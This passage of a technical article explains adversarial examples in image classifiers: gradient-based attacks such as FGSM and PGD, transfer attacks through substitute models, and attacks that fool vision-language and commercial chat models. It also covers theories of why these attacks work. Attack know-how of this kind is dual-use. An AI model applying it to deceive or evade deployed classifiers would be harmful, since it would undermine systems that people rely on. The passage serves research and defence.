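In another experiment, which followed the theorem more closely, the researchers multiplied uniform random noise by a factor α until the network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset.

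In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported that neural networks made high-confidence predictions for pictures people could not recognise as anything, which became known as fooling images. A fooling image doesn't have to resemble a real one, so its maker has far more freedom than an attacker who must keep a photograph looking unchanged.

### Calibration

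A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the test inputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. Suppose a model labels 600 images with 95% confidence and gets 570 right. It labels another 400 with 80% confidence and gets 240 right. The gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 8 points.

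Developers commonly improve calibration by choosing the temperature T that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. But the held-out examples come from P, and calibration is an average over them. Suppose nine out of ten images with 90% confidence are daytime photographs, all labelled correctly, and the tenth is a night photograph, always labelled wrongly. The model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level. If Q contains only the night photographs, the confidence is still 90% but the accuracy is zero. The test-set attack does the same with a single wrongly labelled image. For inputs outside the support of P, calibration on P does not constrain the model's confidence.

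A model can stay calibrated under a shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition for this under covariate shift, where the correct labels keep the same relation to the inputs. At each level of confidence, the average chance that the model is right must be the same under P and Q. In the paper's example, the inputs are numbers, Q is the mirror image of P around zero, and both the model's output and the true class probabilities depend only on the distance from zero, so the calibration error stays the same. An attacker who looks for confident mistakes is trying to break this condition, though an accidental shift might meet it.

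In practice, shifts usually make calibration worse. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found calibration deteriorated under shift even where models kept some of their accuracy. Later models have done better, but the problem remains. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Models adapted from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both on P and under shift. Averaging the predictions of several models improved calibration further.

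For single models, the most effective correction was to add a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration examples. This helped even when the task was reading medical scans, but it often made calibration on P worse. One plausible reason is that the textures push the correction towards lower confidence on all inputs, which improves calibration when the model makes more errors under shift but worsens it when the model performs as it did in testing.

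Dong and colleagues tested a larger shift, from ImageNet's photographs of 1,000 classes to sketches of the same classes. A large vision transformer had an ECE of 55.8% on the sketches, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 53.7%. Their method, which also uses unlabelled sketches, reached 12.9%, and calibration with labelled sketches reached 1.47%. The network's confidence on sketches could therefore be made accurate, but finding the right correction required information about Q. An attacker who can change Q after the correction can make that information out of date.

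### Provably low confidence far away

One remedy is to add unfamiliar inputs to the training set. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images. Near each one, they searched for the image that made the model most confident, and penalised that confidence. For CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on altered noise from 100% to 11.2%, and on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, without raising the test error. Confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images much more closely. The theorem also still applied, because the model was still a ReLU network. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

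A guarantee requires a change to the model itself. Meinke and Hein proposed a classifier that estimates q, the probability that an input came from P. It contains two density models, each a mixture of 100 bell-shaped curves. One describes the training images and the other a large collection of miscellaneous pictures. Training keeps every curve in the second mixture wider than every curve in the first. Far from the data, the first density therefore falls much faster than the second, so q approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K, without changing which label the classifier chooses.

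The same calculation gives an upper limit on confidence for a whole ball of inputs. Around each of 200 noise images per dataset, Meinke and Hein found the largest ball in which their model's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 1.1/K for K classes, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched each ball for the image classified with the highest confidence. The search always found an image that an ordinary network classified with more confidence than the median real test image, but it never found one for their model.

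The improvement was much smaller on inputs similar to the training data. A model trained on CIFAR-100 should be more confident about a CIFAR-100 test image than about a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network was more confident about the CIFAR-100 image in 78.6% of such pairs and the new model in 80.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

PreLoad, a method from Rashid and colleagues, adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and needs no density model. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the values in the network's last hidden layer, while the extra logit is a sum of the squares of those values with only positive weights. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to α and the extra one in proportion to α², so the extra class eventually has the largest logit.

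"Eventually" can mean only at a large α. Suppose the two original classes have logits of 3α and 0, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1α². The extra class overtakes the leading class only when α exceeds 30. At α = 10, the logits are 30, 0 and 10, and the model is still more than 99.99% confident in its original answer. The theorem allows this because it covers only the limit as α grows.

The model's behavior before that limit depends on training. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of the extra class. They set each model's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it let through. When models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on random noise multiplied by 10,000, the ordinary network accepted all of it and PreLoad accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the ordinary network accepted 51.1% and PreLoad 6.0%. A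 network with a plain extra class, without the squares, trained on the same miscellaneous images, accepted a similar 5.7% of the realistic images but has no guarantee far from the training data. The improvement near the data therefore seems to come from the additional training images and not from the part of the design that the proof relies on.

Neither guarantee covers a slightly altered real test image, since it may be very close to the training data. Hein and colleagues tested this case on their noise-trained networks, changing each pixel value by at most a tenth of the full range. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on the altered images was 63.3%, down from 100% with normal training. For CIFAR-100, it was still 86.3%, higher than the same network's 72.8% on the unaltered test images.

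## How can a change too small to see cause a confident error?

An attacker can often change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gives it a wrong label with high confidence. Two research groups found such changes at about the same time, by calculating which way to move each input value. Biggio, Corona and colleagues published first, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Security researchers already knew how to evade linear spam filters, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes a growing belief at the time that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In tests on malware detection, Biggio and colleagues evaded both linear and nonlinear models. They also showed the method on handwritten digits, where a linear classifier classified a "3" as a "7" although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

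Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), reported the effect in deep networks and called the altered images adversarial examples. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled them "ostrich". On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

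In the best-known example, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to each input value, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that this change is too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store.

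### Adding up thousands of small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation with a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Suppose such a model has to tell cats from dogs. It multiplies each of the d input values x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the products and a constant b:

margin = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b.

The margin is the cat logit minus the dog logit. The model answers "cat" if the margin is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Its softmax confidence in that answer is 1/(1 + exp(−|margin|)).

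Now let an attacker move each input value by at most ε. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves x_i down by ε where w_i is positive and up by ε where w_i is negative. Each value then lowers the margin by ε·|w_i|, the most it can contribute, and the total fall is

ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_d|).

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. Suppose ε is 8/255, a common budget in research, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one value by ε can lower the margin by only 0.0016, but changing all of them can lower it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or 4.82. That is enough to take the model from a margin of +2, where it is right with 88% confidence, to −2.82, where it is wrong with 94% confidence.

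Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of d instead of with d. Here the typical total is √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09, which leaves the confidence near 88%. The chosen change is √3,072, or about 55, times as effective. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the ratio would be 388. These ratios are the highest possible, because they assume all the weights are the same size. If a few weights dominate, the ratio is lower, and a model that used only one value would have a ratio of 1.

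The error is confident because the attacker keeps changing the input after the label flips. Moving each value by four steps out of 255 would have been enough to get the answer "dog", but with only 60% confidence. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can stop inputs that barely cross the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly, so an attacker does better to use the whole budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a real linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it behaved much like the one in this calculation. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the most harmful direction. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An RBF network, a type that becomes less confident on inputs far from its training data, misclassified 55.4%, but with an average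 confidence of only 1.2% on those errors.

It is less clear how well the derivation fits deep networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so the formula holds there, but a change can move the image into another region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines from real images and found significantly more in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. The arithmetic still shows that thousands of tiny changes can be enough, but researchers disagree about why deep networks are so sensitive.

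### Searching for the worst change

For a deep network, nobody can read the most harmful change off the weights, so attackers search for it. They look for the change η that solves

maximise loss(x + η, y), with η no larger than ε,

where x is the image and y its correct label. They use the loss because it varies smoothly. Whether the label is right or wrong usually doesn't change when a pixel moves slightly, so it gives no direction to follow.

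Training relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, at about the cost of one training step. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then changes every pixel at once:

η = ε · sign(gradient).

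Each pixel goes up by ε if increasing it would raise the loss, and down by ε otherwise. This is exactly the change derived above for the two-class linear model, but it is an approximation for a deep network because the gradient may change during the step.

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and the usual form today is projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projected" means that if a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8, and each step is 2. Four upward steps take the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so PGD sets it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel can move down again. Biggio and colleagues had already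 combined gradient steps with projection in 2013.

To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label rather than raising the loss for the correct one. Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

Random testing would miss nearly all of these errors. In the linear example, the label changes only if the margin falls by 2, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that random signs lower it that much is below 1 in 10¹¹⁴. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarially chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 made a small digit network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and random noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images. Training on random noise doesn't help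 much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and the gradient-sign attack still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lay in tiny pockets scattered densely among the correctly classified images, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that errors filled long, unbroken stretches along the attack direction. On this view, an attacker doesn't need to hit a rare point exactly. Random noise fails to cause these errors because, in thousands of dimensions, it hardly moves the image in the harmful direction.

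A search can also miss errors that exist. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, with or without the defence. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) explains that if a test finds n failures, at least n exist, but security requires knowing that there are at most n.

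Researchers have since agreed on a common test, which makes it harder to mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is a fixed collection of strong attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all of them fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a normally trained network that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255. The paper adds that any such score is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

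### Measures of size, and what people see

The budget in these examples limits the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one value. The other common measure is the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third, L0, counts how many values changed.

Euclidean length and the L∞ measure don't directly measure how visible a change is. Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives 1.73, since three colour values each change by 1. The lengths are almost equal, though the first change is spread faintly over the whole picture and the second is a bright dot. By the L∞ measure, which takes the largest change to any single value, the dot is about 32 times larger. But L∞ can also be large for a change that is hard to see. Shifting a photograph of a zebra one pixel to the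 left looks like no change at all, yet pixels at the edges of the stripes may go from black to white.

In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow used handwritten digits to compare Euclidean distance with L∞, the largest change to any single pixel. The closest 4 and 9 he compared were 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, but random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8 and left it plainly a 4. In L∞, the noise was the smaller change, at 0.3, while digits of different classes were at least 0.76 apart. He calls it a common misconception that the change must be imperceptible. The limit on its size, ε, only has to keep the original label valid, so he recommends the largest ε that does. The change of 0.25 in the digit experiments is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

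A change can also look natural without being small by any of these measures. In *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), subtle distortions resembling surface wrinkles lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers by 32 to 54 percentage points.

There is some evidence that the same perturbations affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), an early version of the paper on time-limited humans, reported that perturbations computed to fool many models at once sometimes looked more meaningful to people. In one picture, a cat began to resemble a dog. The paper also found that images designed to transfer between vision models influenced the answers of people who had only a limited time to look. This doesn't show that people with plenty of time would make the same mistakes.

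*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) helps explain why such an overlap could exist. A perturbation from one network usually looks like noise. When the researchers averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same image, much of this noise cancelled out and recognisable shapes appeared, in one case resembling frogs. Some of what misleads networks may therefore be faint evidence for another class. But networks remain far more sensitive to it than people are. Salvatore and colleagues write that, after a decade of work, networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

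### Attacking a model without access to it

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which an attacker may not have. But Szegedy and colleagues found that a change computed for one network often fools another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained two small networks on one half and a third on the other. The table shows the share of test digits each network misclassified after changes computed for the first network, and after random noise of similar size.

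| Change to the digits | First network | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for the first network, size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed for the first network, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The third network shared no training digits with the first, yet the enlarged changes caused it to make errors 16 times as often as noise did.

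One reason, in the linear model, is that two models that learn the same task from samples of the same P tend to learn similar weights. In the example with 3,072 weights of size 0.05, if a second model's weights have the same sign as the first model's on a fraction s of the pixels, the change computed for the first model lowers the second model's margin by 4.82 × (2s − 1). With s = 0.6, the margin falls by 0.96, which is 11 times the typical effect of random noise. With s = 0.71, it falls by just over 2, enough to reverse the second model's answer too.

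Models with similar weights should also make the same mistakes, and they often do. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep digit network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and an RBF network both misclassified an image, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, compute changes that fool it, and send the altered inputs to the real target. Biggio and colleagues tested this on malware detectors and found that a substitute trained on only 100 files labeled by the target worked almost as well as full access to the target. Training on the target's labels makes the substitute more like the target, which raises the success rate. Computing one change that fools several substitutes at once also helps. Goodfellow's lecture cites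 an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2016) in which a network correctly classified at most 6% of images computed to fool four other networks. The changes were large, though, at about 17 of 255 steps.

Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection. It makes each attempt less certain to succeed. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report transfer rates from 0.82% to 100% in tests on digits, depending on the types of model involved. But as in the test-set attack, an attacker needs only one success. At the 5.9% rate in the table, that takes about 17 attempts on average, compared with about 48 for unaltered digits.

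### Models that combine images and text

Today's image-and-text models are still susceptible. Many use an image encoder like that of CLIP, a model that turns images and descriptions into lists of numbers and compares them. To classify a photograph, CLIP measures its similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. This similarity also has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so the same search works. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes CLIP as vulnerable to imperceptible changes. The four classifiers in the wrinkle experiment were all versions of CLIP.

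A chat model that accepts images typically processes them with an encoder and passes the output to a language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked only the encoder. This took much less computing power than calculating gradients through the whole system, and it still worked on several models. Whether a change that fools one system also fools another depends mainly on the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested captioning and question answering, and found that changes transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families, even when the systems shared a language model.

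Attacks also transfer to commercial models whose weights are secret. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) computed changes on three ordinary image classifiers and tested the altered images on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o. On average, the five classified 79.2% of the unaltered images correctly but only 56.8% of those altered with the best earlier method. The paper's own method lowered the average by over 9% more. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found the weakness in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. It computed changes on public CLIP models and showed commercial models an original image next to its altered version. The models failed to recognise the two as the same picture, even though the changes were visible. When asked which image someone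 had manipulated, every model chose correctly and pointed to visible noise, but still did not connect the altered image with the original.

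## Are perturbed inputs really outside the training distribution?

Researchers often explain adversarial inputs by saying that they lie outside the training distribution P. This can mean that the attacker's distribution Q differs from P, which is true by construction because the attacker picks inputs that the model gets wrong. The inputs themselves need not be unusual, since every input in the test-set attack comes from P.

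"Outside the training distribution" can also mean that P could not have produced the input. This is an empirical claim, and its truth depends on how P is defined. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so changing one pixel by half a step puts an image strictly outside the support of P, but nobody thinks this explains why a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon. If P includes the random noise of a camera sensor, nearly every image has some tiny probability and so lies within the support.

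Researchers therefore tend to ask whether a perturbed image is far from the data manifold, the thin region of the input space where natural inputs lie. For example, pictures of one printed letter that differ only in horizontal position, vertical position, size and angle form a curved four-dimensional surface inside a space with one dimension per pixel. Adversarial inputs on the manifold are ordinary test errors, and more training data should make them rarer. If they lie off it, more data from P may not help, but a detector might spot them.

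### Errors off the manifold and on it

Amich and Eshete (2022), in *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem*, used an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to compare attacked images with training images. An OOD detector scores how likely an input is to come from a distribution other than P. Their detector learns to describe each image by a list of features, groups the training images into clusters, and scores a new image by its distance from those clusters. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 90% of images altered with the fast gradient sign method and 87% of those altered with PGD. They conclude that adversarial inputs are a special case of distribution shift.

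In their main CIFAR-10 tests, however, each pixel value could change by up to 0.2, which is easy to see and more than six times the common limit of 8/255. In tests with smaller changes, the detector's scores stayed above its threshold down to 0.001. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would undo it. A high score from this detector therefore need not mean that a picture is unfamiliar in any way that matters for its label.

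Being out-of-distribution doesn't by itself explain the error either. When Amich and Eshete darkened the CIFAR-10 test images, the model still classified 50.33% of them correctly, down from 95.19% on the originals. They also trained a network to turn attacked images back into clean ones, which raised the share of the model's originally correct answers that stayed correct under the PGD attack from 2.41% to 74.43%. They take this as further evidence that distribution shift causes the errors. But the network was trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, so it may just have learned to remove that kind of noise.

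Measuring the distance to the manifold directly requires a dataset whose manifold is known. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built one from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random within fixed limits. A program generated the images, so for any altered image they could search for the nearest one the program could have produced in the same typeface. After a PGD attack, the nearest one was almost always the original test image, which means the perturbation had left the manifold at almost a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

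A right angle is less remarkable in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an EMNIST image, than in three. A flat surface through 50 neighbours covers at most 50 of the 784 directions. A random change would have only about 6% of its squared length along that surface, and would move the image off the surface by about 97% of the change's length. The measurement does show that these attacks leave the manifold, but almost any change unrelated to it would leave it too, including the random noise that hardly ever fools a network.

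Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to the manifold. It changed the numbers from which the program draws a letter, such as its angle and scale, to raise the classifier's loss. For real datasets, they trained a separate image generator for each class and had the attack change the generator's inputs. The attack still found errors, some by removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover, which doesn't change the correct label. On-manifold errors were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial inputs and usually needed larger pixel changes. Because the generators only approximate the manifold, some of the images lay slightly off it.

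Small pixel perturbations therefore typically move an input off the manifold, but a model can also make errors on inputs that stay on it. Stutz and colleagues regard the errors on the manifold as ordinary failures to generalise, which more training data should reduce. They argue that more data does not reduce the errors off the manifold.

### Useful but fragile features

An image can lie off the manifold and still contain evidence of the kind that a network learned from P. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations consist largely of such evidence. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over P is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

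average over (x, y) from P of [ y · f(x) ] > 0,

that is, if its sign tends to match the label. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

average over (x, y) from P of [ minimum over allowed changes η of y · f(x + η) ] > 0.

If the second average is negative, the feature is useful but fragile. Suppose the first average is 0.3 and an allowed change can move f by 0.5 in either direction on every image. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature helps on P but points to the wrong class under attack. Ordinary training does not discourage the model from using it, because it lowers the loss on P just as a robust feature would.

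To test whether such features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For each training image, say of a cat, they picked another class, say "dog", and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as "dog". They stored the altered image with the label "dog". They then trained a new network on the altered set and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

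They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, the label was random, so what a person sees in the picture gives no information about it. With ten classes, a network that learned only from visible content would score about 10% on the clean test set. In the other version, the label followed a fixed rule, such as every cat becoming a dog. Visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would call clean cats "dog" and score close to zero. Networks trained on the relabelled images still had good accuracy on the clean test images. They could have learned this only from the perturbations, so a perturbation towards "dog" must contain something that also helps to recognise real dogs.

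This counts against one version of the off-distribution explanation, in which a perturbation pushes the image into a region where the network's answers are arbitrary because training never constrained them. Arbitrary answers would teach a new network nothing about clean photographs. But the altered picture may still be one that P would not produce. Under P, a cat's shape occurs with the faint patterns typical of cats, but the attacker combines it with those typical of dogs. The guarantee for IID data held in the ordinary test because the network used patterns that do predict labels under P, and the attacker then made those patterns misleading.

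In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of a robust network gave nearly the same values for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness, even though this training included no adversarial inputs. When they used a non-robust network to adjust the images instead, the resulting network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. However, the robustness in the first case came indirectly from adversarial inputs, because the network used to adjust the images had been trained on them.

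Several replies dispute how much the relabelling experiment proves. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial inputs that teach a new network nothing that works on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues, who cite Nakkiran, accept that vulnerability can have causes besides fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these other cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The experiment shows that some perturbations contain evidence for the wrong class, but not what share of successful attacks depends on such evidence.

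Another objection, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to Goh, is that their definition of a useful but fragile feature is too loose. The sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can meet it. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but reply that such mixtures could not explain their result, because an attacker would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the resulting images would not recognise clean ones.

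Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of objects that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone.

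### Ordinary error in many dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close to an image we should expect the nearest error to be, given how often the model fails on noisy copies of that image. They found that the expected distance is often very small, even if the model is not unusual.

Add Gaussian noise to an image, so that each of its n values moves by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The total change then has a typical length of σ√n. Suppose the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones is flat and lies at a distance d from the image. The noise causes an error only if it moves the image by more than d towards the boundary. The movement in that one direction is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal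 variable is below t, the error rate in noise is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. The noise has a length of about 5.5 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) and about 39 for one of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), which is 24 and 167 times the distance to the nearest error. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a change of length 0.23 moves each value by only about one brightness step. A model that makes rare errors in heavy noise can therefore have an error too close to the clean image for the difference to be visible. Gilmer describes an adversarial example as "the nearest error" and argues that its existence should not be surprising in a model that makes errors.

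The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies became errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024.

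For noisy images, a theorem about Gaussian distributions limits the typical distance to an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Among all sets of errors with the same probability under the noise, one with a flat boundary is on the whole the furthest from the noisy images. So if any model errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean photographs from which attackers usually start, so the evidence for those comes from the experiments.

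Errors on noisy images are hard to eliminate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of up to σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, compared with 95% for a normally trained network on clean test images. If the boundary is roughly flat, a model that still misclassifies noisy images will also misclassify some inputs close to clean images.

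This account connects attacks with accidental shift, since photographs with heavy noise are a shifted distribution. In the two slices through image space that Ford and colleagues highlight, adding noise and running PGD found errors in the same connected region of misclassified images. On this view, the adversarial input is special only because it is the point in that region closest to the original image. The account doesn't explain why the region exists, and Gilmer's slides leave that question open.

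The link between robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise can also fail. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST network that training on adversarial inputs had made more robust to small perturbations but no better at classifying noisy digits. This could not happen if the decision boundary were flat, because the error rate in noise would then determine the distance from an input to the boundary.

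### Oversized confident regions

Salvatore and colleagues propose that each class's confident region, the set of inputs to which a network gives that class more than 90% probability, is far too large. To sample the region for "cat", they start with random static and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel within the valid range, until the probability passes 90%. They repeat this from many different starting images and measure in how many directions the resulting samples spread.

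One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions, the ratio is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

A cloud with equal variance in three directions and none in the others has a ratio of 3. Variances of 100, 1 and 1 give a ratio of only 1.04, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of a single class it was about 10. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, the researchers defined the region by the similarity between an image and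 a phrase. The region for "a photo of a bedroom" had about as many dimensions as the region for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every image. They illustrate this with a toy model that treats the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D values each. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's width. With D = 3,072, this distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

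If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have confident regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions should lie further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies, and both held. Even in the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% had a few regions with ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from these looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise. When the researchers started from photographs instead of static, the distances to the region for "truck" were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern.

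These correlations do not show that large regions cause vulnerability. The networks were trained differently, and training against attacks could both raise robustness and shrink the regions without one causing the other. The fixed 90% threshold also selects a more extreme set of inputs for a robust network than for a standard one. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60–70% on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%.

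The sampling method is another reason for caution. Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures the spread of the samples, and each sample starts as static, which spreads almost equally in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny change to become 90% confident, the samples are still almost pure static and the ratio stays close to 3,072. If it needs a large change, the samples can differ more from static and the ratio can fall. So the measured dimension and the distance to the region are related partly because of how the researchers collected the samples.

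The account still adds to the finding that networks can be overconfident far from their training data, because it suggests that the regions of unwarranted confidence extend close enough to natural photographs for a small perturbation to reach them.

### Superposition

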